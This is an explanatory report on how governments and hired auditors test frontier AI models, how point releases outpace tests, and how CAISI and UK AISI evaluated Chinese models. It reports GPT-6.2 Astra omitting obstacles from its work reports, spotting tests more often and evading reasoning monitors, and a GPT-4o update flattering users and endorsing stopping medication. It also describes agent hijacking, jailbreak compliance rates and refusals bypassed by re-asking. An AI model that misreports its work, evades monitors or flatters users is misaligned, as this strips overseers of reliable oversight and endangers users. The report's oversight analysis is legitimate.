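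Private evaluators examined Meta's models. Apollo Research tested the first Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. The security company Irregular tested version 1.1 on two sets of hacking tasks it had developed, including CyScenarioBench, as described in its *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta's models therefore had some independent scrutiny, but it came from firms working with Meta, and the government was not guaranteed to see the results before launch.

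### Amazon, Nvidia and smaller developers

Whether Meta is the only major American holdout depends on which companies count as major. CAISI's May announcement named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in addition to its existing partners. It did not name Amazon or Nvidia, and neither is known to have signed a testing agreement since.

Amazon has sold its Nova models to business customers since December 2024, and Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Amazon is better known for renting out computing power and Nvidia for making chips, which may be why the New York Times did not count them among the major developers. Their models have attracted less attention than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so their lack of testing agreements probably matters less for now. This could change quickly, because both companies have the money and the chips to train much larger models.

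No smaller American developer appeared in the May announcement either. Small companies have less to lose than Meta does from poor relations with the federal government, and some will never build a model that interests national security testers. But a small developer can retrain a capable open-weight model without paying to build one from scratch. CAISI would have to find out about such a model before it could ask for access, and it has little capacity to search.

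The public cannot easily tell whether any of these companies joined later. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Much of what outsiders know about testing comes from the companies themselves. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes a company survey with six questions on external testing before deployment.

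### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump held a lunch at the White House for technology executives and afterwards announced a voluntary accord on AI safety. He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

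The accord was mainly Zuckerberg's work. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Three months earlier, the government had been pressing Zuckerberg's company to accept reviews by federal testers. The accord relies on the companies' own staff, their boards and auditors they hire.

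Stan calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promises to put "robust internal controls" on its models and to give the responsible staff enough power to enforce them. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and keep it from hacking into technical systems. Each company also promises to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to consider internal and external auditors' reports.

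The accord sets no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Critics objected to its vague language and reliance on self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

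Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex, although the Commerce Department had been testing such models for about two years.

The original text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

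These commitments are easier to check than the September text because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. They remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the officials Stan lists as attending the meeting works for the government's own AI tester.

### Why a hired auditor is not a government test

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are working, while a government tester measures what a model can do, with and without its safeguards. The auditor might give a company a good report for controls that are excellent, documented and strictly followed, even if its model turns out to be far better at hacking than anyone expected.

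The findings also go to different people. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and as Rugaber and colleagues and Duball describe the accord, it does not require the company to share the report with the government. CAISI's findings go to the officials who would have to respond to an attack. If a new model can break into power companies' networks, those officials can warn the companies and help them prepare, which a board committee is in no position to do.

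The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Government testers do not depend on the developer for income, but they do need access to its models, which it could withdraw if it disliked their findings. They could also come under political pressure.

Government testers can also use secret information. This advantage is clearest for biological and chemical weapons, because a good test requires knowing which steps are hardest for an attacker, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A private auditor could hire people with security clearances but could not use classified material without the government's help. The advantage is probably smaller for hacking, since firms such as Irregular build demanding tests of their own.

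The audits are not tied to model releases. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and launch a new model in January, before the auditor has examined anything.

Auditors can follow a company all year and examine how it uses models internally, which government tests seldom cover. They can also check whether the company fixed the problems earlier tests found. Private firms can hire more people as demand grows, while CAISI has to ask Congress. Auditors could therefore be a useful addition to government testing, but they would be a poor replacement for it. Companies that had already used outside evaluators, as Meta had, may not need to change much to meet the December deadline.

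### Who had signed by December 2026

Signing the accord is a poor indicator of whether a company has agreed to government testing. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia signed the accord but has no known testing agreement. Meta's position is uncertain. Amazon appears to have signed neither the accord nor a testing agreement.

In the table, "none known" means that neither the company nor the tester is known to have announced an agreement, though a confidential one could still exist. The British entries for 2023 are the promises of access that three companies made to Sunak, which were looser than the later agreements. The models listed are examples, and UK AISI had access to some of them before release.

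| Developer | First US testing agreement | First UK agreement | Notable models released before the first US agreement | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 August 2024, since renegotiated | Promise of access, June 2023 | Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Signed |
| OpenAI | 29 August 2024, since renegotiated | Promise of access, June 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) | Signed |
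| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 | Promise of access, June 2023; research memorandum, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Signed by Google |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | Parallel agreement, 2026 | MAI-1-preview (August 2025) | Attended, did not sign |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 | None known | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Signed |
| Meta | None confirmed; in June 2026 it hoped to sign soon | None known | Llama 4 (April 2025), Muse Spark (April 2026) | Signed |
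| Amazon | None known | None known | Nova models (from December 2024) | Attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | None known | None known | Nemotron open-weight models | Signed |

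## Updates and point releases that arrive between tests, 2025 to 2026

Developers usually keep changing a model after a government test, often within weeks. How much this matters depends on whether an update makes the model more capable or only changes how it behaves.

### How a tested model changes

In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model further and released the result as a minor upgrade. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70% to 87.5%.

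A developer can make a reasoning model more capable without changing its weights by giving it more computation per answer, so that it works on a problem for longer or makes more attempts. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its visual puzzles at two settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By August 2026 paying ChatGPT users could choose the model's effort with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update that month. OpenAI tested the update's safety at the lowest effort and its capability at the highest, which is a sensible way to cover the range if the worst behaviour occurs at low effort.

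New tools also add capability. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model alone scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 38.6% when it could run code and search the web. Outsiders often can't tell how much of a gain comes from the tools. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra together with new software for Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks finished 1.9 times faster, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

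A new system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, mostly changes a model's behaviour. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for Grok's account on the social network X, and the account began praising Hitler. xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours and did not involve the underlying model.

Changes to safeguards also alter a model's behaviour, sometimes drastically. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Removing them would presumably undo the improvement just as fast.

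Test results about a model's capabilities tend to stay valid longer than results about its safeguards. If a tester found in March that a model could break into a corporate network, the June version probably can too, and may be able to do more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, treats a one-time measurement of capability as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". But a finding that the safeguards held in March is only weak evidence that they hold in the June version.

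### When a new version needs new tests

The three leading American developers used to set numerical triggers for new evaluations, based on "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations after a more than twofold increase, Anthropic's policy after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework after a sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits, so that a long series of small improvements would eventually lead to a new test. All three companies have since replaced their numerical triggers with qualitative criteria.

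The table compares the wording in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, and two sets of public rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

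| Rule | Trigger | What the developer then does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed | Publishes an analysis of the model's risks | Anthropic ("we determine") |
| OpenAI | "Reasonable grounds" to think the basis for accepting a model's risks is "materially undermined" | Reassesses the risks and updates its report "as appropriate" | OpenAI |
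| Google DeepMind | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Assesses the risks again | Google DeepMind |
| SB 53 | "A substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Publishes a transparency report | The developer, by criteria in its own framework |
| EU Code | A model that is not "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed | Carries out a full risk assessment and reports to the EU's AI Office | The developer at first; the AI Office can question it |

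The developer makes the first judgement in every row. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for a release, but "They decide what is a good argument." This fairly describes the trigger, but Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models. A version that does not set off the trigger should appear in one of those reports, although people may have used it for months by then.

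Anthropic's trigger also concerns capability alone. An update that left a model equally capable but much easier to jailbreak would not set it off.

OpenAI's framework lists further training as an example of a change that could undermine an earlier risk assessment. The company also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decide against an update if the models' capabilities "have not materially changed", if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe under the EU Code. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, a more capable model would be less than a month away about 40% of the time, so the exemption for an imminent successor could often apply.

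SB 53 does not define "substantially modified." It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. OpenAI's framework has no separate definition, and the closest thing to one is its rule for updating reports under EU law.

The EU Code sets the most detailed criteria. A company can treat a model as similarly safe to a reference model only if three conditions hold: the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause severe harm; the model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks; and no known change in the model's design or safeguards would be expected to raise the risk. This is the only one of the five rules that requires a measurement before a company can skip the full process, though the company chooses the benchmarks.

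None of these rules sends an updated model to CAISI or UK AISI, whose access still depends on their own agreements with developers.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Although its name suggests a minor update, GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, which OpenAI compared it with. It solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while GPT-4o solved 33.2%.

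OpenAI clarified its reasoning in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This argument about capability is reasonable, because if o3 could do everything dangerous that GPT-4.1 could, a full set of hacking and biology tests on GPT-4.1 would probably have found nothing new. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so the public had no system card for either model during those two days.

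The argument is weaker for behaviour, because a model less capable than o3 can still have worse safeguards than its predecessor. Within ten days of the release, the Oxford researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o after training on insecure code. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its instructions and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

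The term "frontier model" was also flexible. In February 2025, the first version of OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, then its largest model, said it was not a frontier model. OpenAI later removed the sentence. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 did have a card. SB 53 would now give developers less room to decide which models count, because it defines a frontier model by training computation rather than by the developer's description. It might still not cover GPT-4.1, since OpenAI has never disclosed how much computation was used to train it.

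### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, including delusions and plans to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

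OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable test and trial results.

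There is no documented government test of this update, and a test might well have missed the flattery. The update does not seem to have made GPT-4o much more capable in hacking, biology or chemistry, which are the testers' main subjects. Flattery is within UK AISI's broader remit, but the institute would have needed to suspect a change.

OpenAI counted this as one of several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and the model kept its name throughout. The company has since labeled versions more carefully. Its August 2026 card refers to the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month, because ChatGPT had moved to the new version while Codex and ChatGPT Work still ran the old one. A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to specify which month's version was tested.

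### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI documents its updates in different ways. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described GPT-5.2 and called the approach to safety "largely the same" as before. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra only an appendix to another model's card, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It published a full card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI called that model "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, although its version number suggests an incremental update.

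The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark gains are OpenAI's own figures, as reported in Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The hacking results are UK AISI's, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The safety rows follow Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's card in detail.

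| | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work in several steps) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work on a computer) | 9 percentage points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| UK AISI's hardest simulated network | 12 of 12 attempts completed; GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last |
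| OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement | Met, for the first time in a model OpenAI has released |
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reporting obstacles it met during its work | Omits them more often |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Signs of knowing that it is in a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better, in some tests |

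Officials would have learned little from repeating the British hacking test. GPT-6 Astra had already completed every attempt that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI used for comparison, failed all 12. The large improvement in hacking came with the new generation, not the point release. Biology scores also changed little, according to Mowshowitz, falling slightly on OpenAI's tests for its "High" level of biological risk and rising slightly on those for the more severe "Critical" level.

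The other rows are more worrying. The self-improvement category covers models that could substantially speed up AI research, and according to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had not placed any of its three GPT-5.6 models at that level. A ".2" release thus crossed a formal risk threshold that a full new generation had not. The new version was also harder to test reliably. If a model detects tests more often and hides more from its monitors, a good score is less reassuring than the same score was in September. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores may therefore conceal a decline, which seems plausible but is hard to check from the scores themselves.

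Jailbreak resistance rose and then fell within three months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor was less resistant in testing, and Mowshowitz judged that the adjusted refusals made up for only part of the decline. OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex could substantially reduce how often the model failed to mention obstacles. Customers who use GPT-6.2 Astra through other software may therefore get a less candid model than Codex users do.

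Government testers at UK AISI evidently examined GPT-6.2 no later than four days after its release, since the model's system card reports misaligned behaviour that they found. The contents list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes UK AISI's evaluations of that model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. But OpenAI chose to involve the institute, and the smaller updates in the family have not received the same public attention.

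### "Preview" and "experimental" releases

A developer can also avoid or postpone scrutiny by calling a release unfinished, as Google did when it labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" even though the public could already use it.

Some previews give testers extra time, because problems can surface before the public has access. In mid-2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. OpenAI's description doesn't mention letting officials test the models themselves.

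SB 53 handles the distinction fairly well. It counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, whatever the developer calls the release, unless they were given access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" model open to everyone would need a transparency report, but a preview for a few partners might not. The developer could argue that the preview was mainly for evaluation, even if the partners used it for ordinary work.

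### The arithmetic of release pace

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, counted it as the developer's fourth model in seven weeks. Four reviews at the executive order's maximum of 30 days each would take 120 days of review time, but the releases spanned only about 49 days.

If the four releases were evenly spaced, about 16 days apart, and each 30-day review ended on the day of release, each review after the first would start about two weeks before the previous one finished. The four reviews would span 79 days, and for much of that time the testers would need two teams for Google alone. A single team reviewing the models one at a time would need 120 days, which would delay the fourth model by about six weeks.

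OpenAI was updating its models just as quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an update to two smaller models, published on 7 October. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, another update to Luna on 29 October, and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. If each release had required a 30-day review beforehand, three reviews would have been running at once from 29 September to 7 October, and again from 18 to 26 October. This list leaves out specialised products, such as the cybersecurity model, image generator and live version of ChatGPT documented on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page for the same autumn.

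These are upper limits, because the reviews can be shorter and the government is unlikely to want to examine every small model. But five companies have announced agreements with CAISI, and just two of them made eight releases in about seven weeks.

### Lighter checks for updates

One objection to retesting every change is that it would waste evaluators' limited time. CAISI is small, and most updates fix bugs, cut costs or adjust tone. Each repeat test of a slightly cheaper model takes people away from models that no government has examined. Anthropic makes a related point in its policy, suggesting that one analysis could cover a broad category of models instead of a single release.

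Random variation in scores makes strict rules even less attractive. A rule requiring a full test after any rise in score would have led to an unnecessary test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, when its score on the American hacking challenges rose by one challenge between the two joint tests.

Most proposals therefore call for a quick automated check first and a thorough test only if the results look different. OpenAI made this case in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, writing that "More frequent deployments require scalable evaluations." Its newer governance framework says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations, and lists the release of an updated model as one possible occasion. The EU Code's lightweight benchmarks serve the same purpose but are a condition for skipping the full assessment.

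Government testers could do this too. UK AISI's automated tier takes one or two weeks per model, so four Google models would take four to eight weeks. One team could finish within the 79 days and have some time to look more closely if one of the models does unexpectedly well.

In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cited reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, and quoted Heidecke's view that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that same month, after it passed the company's automated tests. Quick checks find only the kinds of change that someone has already written a test for, and they will find fewer of them in models that recognise tests.

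Small updates can also add up to a large change without triggering a test. For example, a tester might order a full test whenever a score rises by at least five points, while the developer ships six updates that each add three. If the tester compares each version with the one before it, no update triggers a test, and the model ends up 18 points above the version that the tester examined. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would trigger a full test at the second update.

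Testers also have to know that an update exists. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 change to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised users that it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not mention government testers in that promise.

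## Chinese and other foreign models tested after release, January 2025 to December 2026

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, both in a free app and as published weights. Within a week the app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to build AI. There is no documented government test of R1 before its release. CAISI published its first results for the model on 30 September, more than eight months later.

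### Why testers have to wait

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. In January 2025 the department put Z.ai on a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A Chinese developer that gave CAISI an unreleased model would be giving it to a government that is trying to slow the developer down.

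A Chinese developer would also get less from voluntary testing than an American one does. OpenAI and Anthropic receive findings privately and can fix weaknesses before launch. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of leading Chinese models, and officials have used the results to promote American ones. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

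Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so testers don't need the developer's help once a model is released. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. This is better in one respect than the access American companies give, because the developer cannot watch the tests or adjust the model to pass them. The drawback is that everyone else can download the model on the same day.

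### CAISI's evaluations from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

The table lists CAISI's main published evaluations of Chinese models. All of them appeared after the public could use the model.

| Model | Public release | Results published | Comparable American model, according to CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | None given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | None given, but behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in hacking and programming |
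| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Report dated 8 July 2026 | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older; in hacking, Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, jointly with UK AISI | None given |

The delays have become shorter, though the GLM-5.2 report probably came out later than its stated date. It gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the published version appeared at least a month after the model.

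In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in programming and hacking. One of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

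CAISI published the hijacking result in September, when many people were already using the models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The result would have helped a developer deciding in February whether to build an email assistant on R1, but it was not yet available.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The individual scores were more mixed. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, the same as V3.1, but 50.5% of those in CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. In mathematics, it beat GPT-5 on one of two tests.

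In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. CAISI's 2025 finding that American models were better value therefore no longer held for the newest DeepSeek model.

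CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the most detailed safeguard tests. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests, such as writing an attack program. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that required building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The safeguards seem to respond more to malicious wording than to the danger of the task.

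GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show that they would work in practice. But Chinese models have had relevant knowledge for some time. According to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%.

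Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, but according to CAISI, the company had reported no benchmark results of its own for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking clearly better than DeepSeek had in 2025. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to the model did work, but they needed more attempts than against other open-weight models. None of these protections restrains someone who runs the model privately, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

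### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI has to combine results from very different tests before it can say that one model is eight months behind another. It does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Averaging the percentages would not work well, because a five-point gain on an easy mathematics test means something different from a five-point gain on a hard hacking test.

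The method treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an unknown ability, θ, and every task has an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that it solves the task is 50%. The probability approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as it falls below. CAISI uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. Within a benchmark, a model gets no extra credit for solving a task that most others fail, because only the number of solved tasks counts. The difficulties matter when models have taken different tests, as older and newer models often have, because they let CAISI compare a score on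 hard tasks with a score on easier ones.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale like the one for chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means the odds of solving any given task are ten times higher. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 53% of the time.

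DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference, which means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. V4 Pro scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, but their margins of error overlap.

In the last step, CAISI converts points into months. It plots each country's frontier models by release date, counting only those more capable than every earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line through them. It can then find when American models reached the level of a new Chinese one. GPT-5 came out about eight months before V4 Pro and performed similarly. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error would correspond to only about two weeks.

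### Disputes over the eight months

The choice of benchmarks can change a result by much more than the margin of error. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap with DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro was roughly level with its American rivals. CAISI and DeepSeek mostly chose different tests, so both may have reported their scores accurately.

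Nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit in CAISI's evaluation came from three of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 79% |
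| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Mathematics (three competitions) | 96–97% | 96–100% |

Outsiders cannot repeat two of the three decisive tests, because PortBench and the relevant ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the third, the hacking test, from a subset of the tasks.

The secrecy of the two private tests is a good reason to trust them, because a developer can train a model on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its score. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The large gap on the private tests suggests that V4 Pro really was weaker on unfamiliar problems. It is less clear that "eight months" is the right summary, because the formula assumes that each model has a single level of ability. That assumption does not fit V4 Pro well,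 since it matched the frontier in mathematics but was far behind in hacking.

CAISI also changed the scale between reports. It weighted five domains equally for V4 Pro but used only four for GLM-5.2, leaving out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest domains. The apparent reduction in the lag from eight months to six may therefore partly reflect the new mix of tests.

CAISI has an interest in showing that American AI is ahead, so independent results are useful. UK AISI tested the same two models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, on hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier,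 which agrees with CAISI's estimate for hacking. V4 Pro performed like a closed model released five months earlier.

The models did worse on UK AISI's simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to tune its methods to them.

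A criminal might care more about a model's price than about whether it is a few months behind. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at advertised prices. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but UK AISI got around this by asking again.

### The Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to the public on hosted services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI had intended to wait for the weights before testing the model, but it and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due.

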